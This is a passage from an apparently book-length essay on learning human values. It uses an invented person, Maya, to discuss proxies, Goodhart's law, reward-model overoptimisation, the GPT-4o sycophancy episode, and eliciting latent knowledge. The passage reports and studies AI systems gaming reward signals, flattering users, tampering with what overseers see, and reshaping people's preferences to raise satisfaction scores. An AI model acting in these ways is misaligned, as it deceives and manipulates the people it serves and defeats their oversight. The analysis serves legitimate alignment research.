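Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same problem, mainly for AI systems. When a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Some researchers train a second program to recognise goals from a system's internal states, but they have to choose the examples of goal-directed systems that it learns from. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is probably too strong, since most measurements rest on assumptions and some assumptions are much better supported than others. Brain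 data could rule out many explanations that behaviour leaves open, including the possibility that Maya values nothing, but the data would be less likely to show how much her pleasure at eleven should count against her regret at seven.

### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong later outlined a research agenda for constructing a person's values from *partial preferences*, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another in a situation as the person pictures it. At eleven at night, Maya thinks one more episode would be better than going to bed, but at seven the next morning she thinks going to bed would have been better. She also has preferences about her preferences, such as trusting her morning judgements more than her late-night ones. The machine would use these higher-level preferences to decide how to combine the lower-level ones, and eventually produce a value function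 covering whole histories of the world.

This plan is attractive partly because many of the normative assumptions would come from Maya herself. It still needs at least one outside assumption, that her higher-level preferences should override her others. Those preferences may be no wiser than the rest, particularly if she took them from a self-help book. People also say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them literally.

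Critics also object that the plan sets out a neat sequence of steps without explaining how to do the hardest parts of them. Extracting a partial preference, for example, already runs into the pointers problem, since a system trained only to predict Maya may not share her concepts. Some machine learning optimists think this will turn out to be an ordinary problem of generalising from examples. They suggest the machine could list every plausible interpretation of what Maya has said, find cases where the interpretations conflict, and ask her about those. This would help with everyday questions but work less well for very unfamiliar ones, to which people tend to give hasty and contradictory answers.

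### Whether language models already have the assumptions

If people share normative assumptions, their writing should be full of them. In novels, advice columns and arguments between friends, people constantly distinguish what someone wanted from what they foolishly did. A language model trained on such text would probably describe a person who stays up late most nights and regrets it as giving in to temptation. It starts with assumptions that the machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem lacks.

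Its developers would still be assuming that people's common judgements about mistakes are mostly right. This is reasonable for bedtimes but riskier where people disagree. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so a model's conclusions about Maya may depend on whose writing it was trained on most.

A model could also have absorbed the right assumptions but not use them when it infers someone's values from their choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Deep Value Benchmark*. In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that understood the choices would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that had learned only the surface pattern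 would recommend more family doctors.

In the experiment, a language model read 5, 20 or 40 choices an imaginary user had made, each between two AI tools. The user always chose the tool that expressed a particular value, such as avoiding harm, and that tool always had a particular surface feature too, such as a formal style. The model then had to predict a new choice in which the researchers had swapped the surface features, so that one tool expressed the value and the other had the surface feature.

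The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and each scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, while explicitly telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%. Results varied by value, from well below average for keeping promises to 51% for tradition.

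A low score isn't always an error, because a value and a surface feature explain the user's earlier choices equally well, and some people do care about a formal style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that values and surface features rarely coincide so perfectly in real life. To check their material, they told human participants which value the user held, and the participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time. This doesn't show what people would infer from the choices alone. The language models also did well when they were told the values, which suggests that they recognise a value but don't readily infer it from a pattern of choices.

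The nine models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, all much older than the leading models of late 2026, so the figure may be different now. The test also covered only which of two features the user cared about, and none of the user's choices were mistakes. A machine advising Maya would have to work out both which features she cares about and which of her choices are mistakes. It could often learn what she cares about by asking a question, such as whether she would see a specialist who explained things well. If it asked about her evenings, it would also have to decide whether to ask at noon or at eleven.

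## Replacing a person's values with something simpler

Instead of asking a machine to learn her values, Maya could give it a number to maximise, such as her salary, her hours of sleep, her average mood or her rating of her life. Each is much easier to compute than her value function, and in ordinary circumstances each tends to rise when her life goes better. Hand-picked proxies are a good first test of premise 5, that an estimate stays good when an optimiser uses it, because everyone can see what is in the formula.

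### Approximations and substitutes

Someone who uses a proxy as an *approximation* treats it as evidence about something else and corrects it when it misleads. If Maya's sleep tracker gives her 60 out of 100 for the night of her father's birthday party, she can decide that the evening was worth it and that the score doesn't reflect that. If she uses the score as a *substitute*, it defines success, so a 60 means that going to the party was a mistake, whatever the party was like.

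A simple formula can work well. In chess, for example, a score that counts only wins and losses needs no correction. Van Roy (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that this works because a player cares about everything else on the board, including the queen, only as a means to winning. Very little in Maya's life matters to her only as a means to a single goal.

When a system is built to optimise an approximation of what a person values, the approximation can replace the person's values without anyone deciding that it should. The engineers of a video app may know that hours watched are only a rough sign of enjoyment, but the app will still recommend whatever increases hours watched until one of them changes the formula.

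In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky gives a way to tell whether someone accepts a proxy as a complete statement of their values. He describes people who believe they have found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe, such as maximising complexity. When asked what would happen to mothers' love for their children, they answer that the relationship is complex, so the machine would encourage it. Yudkowsky objects that the machine would look for something more complex instead. He adds that these people are recommending complexity because it promotes love, so they must value love too. If they valued only complexity, they would say that love matters because it adds complexity, and would give it up if it didn't.

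Maya can try this on her salary. If she wants to maximise it so that she can afford to visit her father more often, she values the visits, and should set the salary target aside when pursuing it would mean missing too many of them.

### What a short formula leaves out

Yudkowsky doesn't expect any simple formula to pass this test. He thinks evolution left people with many separate desires, and that a mother doesn't deduce from a more basic principle that she should love her daughter. He says reducing human morality to a simple function is like compressing a large computer file to 10 bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 files, so almost no large file could be recovered.

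How much it matters to leave out one of a person's values depends on how that value combines with the others. Suppose Maya cares about ten features of an outcome, each scored from 0 to 1. An outcome that scores 1 on nine features and 0 on the tenth is worth 9 out of 10 if its total value is the sum of the scores, but 0 if it is their product.

*Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky published in 2009, claims in effect that some human values multiply. He imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one:

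- Without boredom, a mind might replay its single best experience until the end of time.
- Without any concern for what its feelings are about, a mind might feel that it had made discoveries, found love and helped its friends, but do none of these things.
- Without any concern for conscious experience, a machine might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this one is possible.

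He claims only that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would. In the 2007 essay he adds the case of a superintelligence that wants for us everything we want for ourselves except control over our own lives. Maya has most reason to worry about this omission. A machine that chose her job, her friends and her bedtime could score well on every item she had thought to list and still leave her no control over her life.

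In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that human values are complex by imagining an immensely powerful genie that follows existing moral theories literally. If it were told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same moment. If the instruction defined pleasure as a pattern of human brain activity, the genie could alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground produced as much of that activity as possible. If it were told to minimise human suffering, it could kill everyone painlessly.

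Muehlhauser and Helm think that if the genie's goal were to satisfy people's desires, it would probably find it easier to change them. One person's preferences can contradict each other, so that no world satisfies them all, and different people's preferences conflict too. The genie could avoid both problems by making everyone want nothing except to lie on the ground.

These thought experiments are fairly good evidence that pleasure and satisfied desires are incomplete accounts of what people value, since almost nobody would choose the results. They are much weaker evidence about an app that can only choose videos. Still, even a weak optimiser can sometimes raise its score by changing the person, for instance by getting Maya used to low-quality, repetitive videos.

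### Whether small errors matter

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that these examples show that value is fragile. She points out that they all delete an entire component of human values, whereas a system that learns from data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong. Human faces could be called fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* also notes that Yudkowsky's examples all involve forgetting a dimension of value, although his claim is more general.

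Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied that the relevant image is the one a machine rates as most facelike. A face generator produces typical examples, which resemble the photographs it learned from, whereas an optimiser searches all possible images for the highest score, including images unlike any photograph. When researchers search without restrictions for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange, unrecognisable patterns.

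Both points seem right, and they apply to different machines. Grace's comparison is a reason to trust a machine that suggests the kind of plan people like Maya are usually glad they followed. It is a much weaker reason to trust one that searches every possible plan for the highest score.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to reconstruct the argument for fragility in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). Two value functions may mostly agree about familiar options, but a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where they may stop agreeing. If the agreement disappears completely there, the best option according to one function will be no better than a random option according to the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anybody. Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, because someone would need to explain when and why the agreement disappears.

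He also points out that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experience for ever, or with happy lives inside experience machines. If small differences in values are fatal, Yudkowsky should fear a future optimised for these people's values almost as much as one optimised for paperclips. Maya should likewise fear a future optimised for her aunt's values, or for the values she held before she last changed her mind. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the hypothesis that people would converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough, which he calls strong and convenient.

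Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than paperclips. He suggests much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with the power to rearrange everything. Maya and her aunt don't need identical values to get along, partly because neither can remake the world without the other's consent.

The damage from a slightly wrong value function depends on the size of the error, how many options the optimiser can reach, and whether anyone can stop it. A flawed function that is harmless in a machine that shows Maya three flats to choose from could be disastrous in one that controls her city.

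### Settling for a simpler goal

A worse goal that people can install might be the better choice if nobody can write down the right one. Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) defends research into simpler goals as a fallback. He accepts that extrapolated volition would probably be a better goal for a superintelligence, but says that programming it is far beyond anyone's ability. A failed attempt could leave the machine with an essentially random goal.

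The fallback could be the better choice if it is more likely to work. In an invented example, an ideal goal is worth 100 but has only a 10% chance of working and is worth nothing if it fails, so its expected value is 10. A cruder goal that is worth 40 and has a 60% chance of working has an expected value of 24. Bostrom's own candidate would have the machine give some influence over its actions to other AIs that may exist elsewhere in the universe, in the hope that some of them have values like ours. There is little basis for estimating its chance of working, but his general argument doesn't depend on this particular candidate.

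Bostrom also observes that a limited quantity of resources can satisfy some human values. A machine that gave those values only a small weight might therefore still provide for people well if it had enough resources. Similarly, Maya could ask a machine to get her to bed by midnight on five nights a week, rather than to maximise her sleep. Once it had met that target, it would have no reason to cancel dinner with a friend to give her another ten minutes in bed. But a modest target doesn't limit how the machine reaches it, so it could still cancel her visits to her father to free up those five nights.

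Another option is to keep several objectives without merging them. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, warns that an exchange rate between objectives that looks sensible in present conditions can look absurd in others. For example, if Maya's machine values an hour with her father at £50, a large enough salary will justify never seeing him again. Eckersley's own examples mostly concern how to rank populations. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of them can satisfy several principles at once that most people find compelling.

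Eckersley recommends letting the machine leave some comparisons open, and proves that one open comparison isn't enough when a person's judgements go round in a circle. Suppose Maya thinks moving is better than staying because of the work, splitting the week is better than moving because it puts off leaving, and staying is better than splitting the week because of her father. If the machine accepts the first two comparisons and leaves only the last one open, the first two imply that splitting the week is better than staying, which settles the last one. The machine therefore has to leave at least two open. It could then ask Maya, do nothing, or look for a fourth option that is clearly better. Eckersley admits that none of these responses is ideal, but they are probably acceptable for a machine that only gives advice.

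### Goodhart's law

While discussing monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this can happen. The differences are easier to see in an example where Maya's machine judges her friendships by how many messages she and her friends exchange.

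- *Regressional*: the proxy is partly noise, so picking the highest score also picks noise. Her busiest month for messages was probably a sociable one, but it may also have included a long discussion about when to meet.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the proxy and the value no longer go together. Five hundred messages a day might mean that a friend is in crisis.
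- *Causal*: the proxy and the value go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the value. Close friends write to each other a lot, but a machine that sent messages on Maya's behalf wouldn't make her friendships closer.
- *Adversarial*: other people have goals of their own and exploit the proxy. A messaging company that wanted a good rating from the machine could prompt her friends to send one-word replies.

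The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Let a machine score 1,000 flats for Maya, where

score = value + error,

and value and error are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (a standard normal distribution). The largest of 1,000 draws from such a distribution is about 3.2 on average, so the best flat is worth about 3.2. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. On average, value and error contribute equally to a high score. The winning flat is therefore worth only about 2.3.

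Maya still does well, since an average flat is worth 0. She will be disappointed if she expects 4.6, but the machine could correct its forecasts by halving every score, which wouldn't change the ranking. Searching more flats also continues to help. With a million flats, the top-scoring flat scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4, although the best one available is worth 4.9.

The ranking should change if some scores are less reliable than others. For a flat much like those Maya has lived in, the error might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the machine should keep 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 80% of the score. For a houseboat, the standard deviation might be 2, so the machine should keep 1/(1 + 2²) = 20%. An optimiser that ignored this difference would choose a houseboat that scores 5 over a flat that scores 2, even though the houseboat is worth an estimated 1.0 and the flat 1.6.

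These fairly comforting results depend on the errors having a normal distribution, which makes huge ones extremely rare. If a bug makes the machine overrate one randomly chosen flat out of the 1,000 by 20 points, that flat will almost always win. On average it will be worth 0, so the search will have done no better than picking a flat at random. Yet the bug adds only 20/1,000 = 0.02 points to the average error, so a test of average accuracy would probably miss it.

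### When the formula omits something

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a more systematic error. In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and the machine's formula includes only some of those things.

Suppose Maya has ten free evenings a fortnight, and spends x of them on a course that would improve her career and y with her father. Their value to her is √x + √y, so each extra evening on either adds less than the one before. She now spends four evenings on each and has two unplanned. The machine's objective is to maximise x, and it has no information about y.

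| Evenings on the course | Evenings with her father | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the machine uses the unplanned evenings, and Maya is better off. With six evenings on the course, she is very close to the best possible value, which is 4.47 with five evenings on each. After that, each extra evening on the course comes out of her time with her father. At nine evenings she has lost everything she gained, and the last step leaves her worse off than when she started.

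The proxy rises throughout, so looking at it wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone who checked the machine only at the beginning would have seen the proxy and Maya's value rise together, and might have concluded it was safe to leave the machine running.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete formula indefinitely makes the person's value arbitrarily low. In this example the loss is limited, because Maya's value falls only to 3.16 if she never sees her father. If her value were ln x + ln y, it would fall without limit as y approached 0. That sum equals ln(xy), so this is the case where values multiply and losing one ruins the rest.

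They also examined two remedies. One is to let the formula refer to everything in the situation, for instance by telling the machine to leave alone whatever its goal doesn't mention. It would then stop at six evenings on the course and four with her father. The other is to let the person update the formula as the machine works. Maya could review her calendar every fortnight and add her father to the formula when she noticed that she was seeing less of him. The proxy remains an approximation, but this remedy works only if she notices the loss in time and can still reverse it, which is easier with a missed month of visits than with a job she has already turned down.

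Better still, the machine could ask before doing much damage. Van Roy applies this idea to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. A genie that knew it might have misunderstood him could have asked whether he meant food too.

### Treating a means as an end

A formula that includes everything that matters can still go badly wrong if it gives a small reward to something that is useful only as a step towards something else. Van Roy shows this with an abstract three-state example, which could describe a freelance friend of Maya's. She waits an average of 98 weeks for the chance of a big contract, loses 1 unit of value in the week she spends preparing a bid, and gains 20 units the following week when she wins the contract. Over the 100 weeks, she gains an average of (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 units a week.

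Suppose her machine's formula gives the week of preparation +1 instead of −1, because people who prepare bids tend to do well. By this formula, submitting the bid and waiting for the next chance earns (20 + 1)/100 = 0.21 points a week. Preparing the same bid forever earns 1 point a week, so the machine recommends that. Following the recommendation gives her −1 point a week, the worst possible result in the example.

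The formula is correct for the contract and the waiting, and off by only 2 units for the preparation. Something similar happened in a real experiment that Van Roy describes, in which a program learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the program climbed to the top and stayed there.

This mistake is easy to make with hand-picked proxies because many of them, such as money, qualifications and hours at a desk, are means to something else. Maya's machine could keep her saving for a deposit long after she should have bought a flat.

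### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies optimise for simple proxies for what users value, so researchers can compare the results with what users say they want. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Twitter ranked posts largely by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by liking or replying.

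In February 2023 the researchers collected the posts that this ranking put at the top of each participant's timeline, along with the most recent posts from accounts the participant followed. Without knowing which set was which, the participants rated how each post made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

Overall, the participants slightly preferred the posts chosen by the ranking, so engagement was a somewhat useful proxy. But they did not prefer the ranking's political posts. Of these, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the political posts among the most recent ones. The ranked posts also made the participants feel worse about their political opponents.

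When the researchers ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted, participants saw less anger and hostility. But they also tended to see less from the other side, which could reinforce their existing opinions.

The experiment is good evidence that a widely used proxy can do reasonably well on average but fail for one important kind of content. It doesn't show which ranking was better by the participants' own values, because what people say they want is also a proxy, and some may have been embarrassed to ask for more angry posts. Participants also rated individual posts, so the ratings don't show whether anyone would have been happier, a year later, to have spent their evenings on one timeline rather than the other.

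### When people adopt the measure

Maya can correct a proxy only while she still cares about the things it misses. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people lose this ability. Someone begins with rich and subtle values, or is still developing them. An institution or a device then offers a simpler version, usually a number, which comes to dominate the person's decisions. A student who came to university to learn may end up caring mainly about her grades, or someone who bought a step counter to get healthier may end up caring mainly about the steps.

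Nguyen objects that such people hand over a part of their lives that they should work out for themselves. An institution needs a measure it can apply to everyone, so the measure leaves out whatever is particular to one person. People who adopt it take on ready-made values when they could have adjusted their own to fit their lives. Maya's sleep score, for example, was made for millions of users and can't reflect that a late phone call from her father is worth being tired for.

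Value capture also makes a bad proxy harder to detect. Suppose that after a year with the tracker, Maya judges her evenings by its score and no longer minds the loss of the phone calls. A researcher comparing the score with her judgement would find almost perfect agreement, and might conclude that the tracker had learned her values. It would be better to compare the score with what she said before she bought the tracker, and to ask her about things the score leaves out, such as how often she speaks to her father.

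Even then, a change in Maya's values needn't be a mistake. She might have bought the tracker because she wanted to care more about sleep, just as people join running clubs hoping to become keener on running. The researcher would have to find out whether she chose the change or drifted into it, and whether she would still endorse it if she remembered what she used to care about.

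## When the prediction becomes the target

Maya could avoid hand-picked numbers like the sleep score by having the machine maximise its own prediction of how satisfied she will be. An optimiser would still be trying to raise a number, though this one seems safer because it can draw on everything the machine has learned about her. Premise 5 is that the machine's estimate stays good when an optimiser uses it.

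### Why a predictor becomes a proxy

The machine's estimate of a plan, like its scores for the flats, is the plan's real value to Maya plus some error. The optimiser picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it favours plans that the machine overrates as well as plans that are good.

The winning estimate will therefore usually be too high, but the winning plan may still be good. In the flats example, where the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to value, a wider search kept helping Maya. Optimisation will hurt her only if something else goes wrong. For example, the errors might occasionally be enormous or grow as the plans get stranger, or a plan might raise the estimate by changing what Maya sees or changing Maya herself.

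A perfect predictor would have no errors to exploit, but even the best digital twins are far from perfect.

### Training a reward model

Developers of language models already maximise predictions of human approval. They first build a *reward model*, a network trained to predict human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The network gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices using the formula

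P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 1 unit more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. This is the same assumption of noisy rationality that the machine used to interpret Maya's evenings.

Developers then use the scores to improve the language model's answers. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the model over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is useful because it can score millions of answers that nobody has read, but this also means nobody checks most of its scores.

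### The true score rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimise too hard for a reward model's scores. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to pick the better answer in each pair. They trained smaller reward models on these choices, then maximised the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

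The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones, a measure of how far optimisation has changed the system's behaviour. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives the following results.

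| Number of answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19.7 | 0.50 |

Choosing the best of a thousand answers works better than choosing from ten, but choosing from a billion works worse than either. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in quality. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

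Ordinary noise like that in the flats example can't explain the fall, because the true value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and the optimiser will then produce answers that are far too long. Similarly, a machine that had learned that Maya enjoyed two-week holidays more than one-week ones might recommend a holiday far longer than she would enjoy.

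### Errors with heavy tails

Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to stop the system from moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this may not work if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Huge errors are then much more likely than in a normal distribution.

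Suppose the machine overrates one plan in a million by 1,000 points. If it recommends such a plan 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by 10 points. The KL divergence is only about

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) = 0.09.

If it overrates one plan in a trillion by a million points, it can gain the same 10 points by making that plan one in every 100,000 of its recommendations, with a KL divergence of about 0.00016. The score rises a lot while the behaviour hardly changes, and Maya is no better off.

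Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to value, and value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They tested two reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But they expect that errors and value are related in practice, and that future reward models could have heavier tails. Their first theorem shows only that a system could exploit heavy tails while incurring little penalty, not that training would produce such a system.

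### How much more data helps

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation also affects methods that learn directly from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance can start to fall before these methods have gone through the training data once.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K,

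gain in true value ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values and p is the proportion of answers relevant to a given question. If σ and p are both 1 and K is large, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 and a million allow at most 5.4. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 38%. The model also implies that developers should let K grow roughly in line with the logarithm of M, because going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

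The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score grew about as slowly as the theory predicted, even when noise reversed a third of the gold model's choices. The exact formula is uncertain because a slightly different curve fitted some results equally well, but growth in proportion to the data fitted badly. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model's preferences in place of people's.

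### A very capable optimiser

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, considered an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They proved that, under certain conditions, the agent does worse than one acting at random unless the score contains a very large amount of information about what people value. The minimum number of bits is

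D / p,

where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on the gap between an acceptable result and the result of maximising an arbitrary goal. If values run from −1 to 1, an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and an arbitrary goal leads to about 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the machine needs about 4 billion bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one, so Maya would have to answer a question every ten seconds for more than 1,200 years.

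This theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. If that chance is one in a thousand, the minimum falls to 4,000 answers, or about eleven hours of questions. They doubt that grouping would help this much, because similar outcomes may all be reachable or all be out of reach. Their doubt seems wrong for Maya's everyday decisions, because she can often find a similar flat if someone else takes the one she wants. The theorem is more worrying for a machine that could rearrange much of the world, because the good outcomes among those it could bring about may be rare and hard to describe.

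### Learning the raters' mistakes

In the gold-model experiments, the gold model's choices were correct by definition. Real raters make mistakes, and a reward model learns to predict those too. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an accurate reward model will give the wrong answer a higher score. Making the reward model more accurate, or collecting more ratings of the same kind, won't help. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

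Flattery is a familiar result of maximising approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called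 this the wrong decision.

The reward signal seems to have worked as intended, because users did approve of the answers, at least at first. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The company said it would add tests for flattery and would block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives flattery in OpenAI's chat models as an example of a problem that has persisted despite attempts to fix it.

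A machine that maximised Maya's approval of its advice could do the same. It might tell her that moving was brave if she was leaning towards the new job, or that staying was loyal if she was leaning towards staying. She would probably give the advice a good rating either way.

### How things look and how they are

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem with the example of a machine that guards a diamond. The machine considers many plans and predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each one. It chooses the plan whose predicted video people would rate most highly. It might find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it in place.

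To predict that video correctly, the machine must somehow represent that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information. The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they know the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when they don't.

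Two reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* turns the machine's own information into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever the person would be right. When a plan fools the person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is still there.

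Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases, the direct translator matches 980 of their labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. Even if the labels are perfect, nobody can be sure which reporter training will produce. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable machine could find plans that fool all of them.

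Maya has a similar problem with her father. A machine whose goal was to make her believe he was safe could arrange for him to call only when he was rested and cheerful. If she asked whether he was managing well, a human simulator would say yes, because she would conclude that from the calls. The machine might not tell her the true answer even if it had already matched "managing well" to something in its model of the world, which was the difficulty in the pointers problem.

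Christiano and colleagues reject any training method if they can describe a plausible case where it fails. A method they reject could still work on most real systems. But an optimiser searches for the cases where a method fails, so it is reasonable to want more than good average performance.

### Making the person easier to satisfy

Even a machine that reported everything truthfully could raise Maya's satisfaction by changing what satisfies her. Suppose it predicts how she would rate each of three plans for her evenings, first by her present values and then by the values she would have after a year of following that plan.

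| Plan | By her present values | By her values a year later |
|---|---|---|
| See more of her father and friends | 7 | 7 |
| Get used to undemanding videos | 3 | 9 |
| Learn to play the cello | 4 | 8 |

A machine that maximises her satisfaction a year from now will choose the videos. She will say she is satisfied, so the prediction will be correct. To prevent this, the machine could score every plan by her present values, but it would then undervalue anything she would have to learn to love. It could instead require a plan to do well by both her present and her future values, but that would also rule out the cello.

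The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the cello from the videos, because both score low now and high later. As with the sleep tracker, the distinction depends on which changes in herself Maya would welcome.

A system can learn to manipulate people without anyone designing it to. If developers train it to increase satisfaction over many months, training will reinforce whatever raised the later ratings, including changes in the users. They could reduce this incentive by training it only on the rating of its next answer, but OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for the flattery.

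### Predictions that change choices

A machine can also affect what people do just by making predictions about them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with 1,305 people in four experiments based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's paradox.

Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always contained $1. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the second box contained $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Their choice could no longer affect the contents, so taking both boxes would always earn them $1 more.

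In the larger of the two experiments that compared the AI with a random device, 42% to 45% of participants took only the second box when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when the contents were random. In the smaller one, the figures were 41% and 26%. The AI hadn't predicted anything, so the participants' belief was enough to change their choices. Belief in a human expert's prediction also had this effect. In imagined situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 37% of the time when a human expert had supposedly made a prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when nobody had.

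Giving up the dollar can make sense to someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability a, she expects 3a dollars from taking only the second box and 1 + 3(1 − a) dollars from taking both. Taking only the second box is better only if a is more than two-thirds. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Naito and Shirado also conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy can't fully explain the choices.

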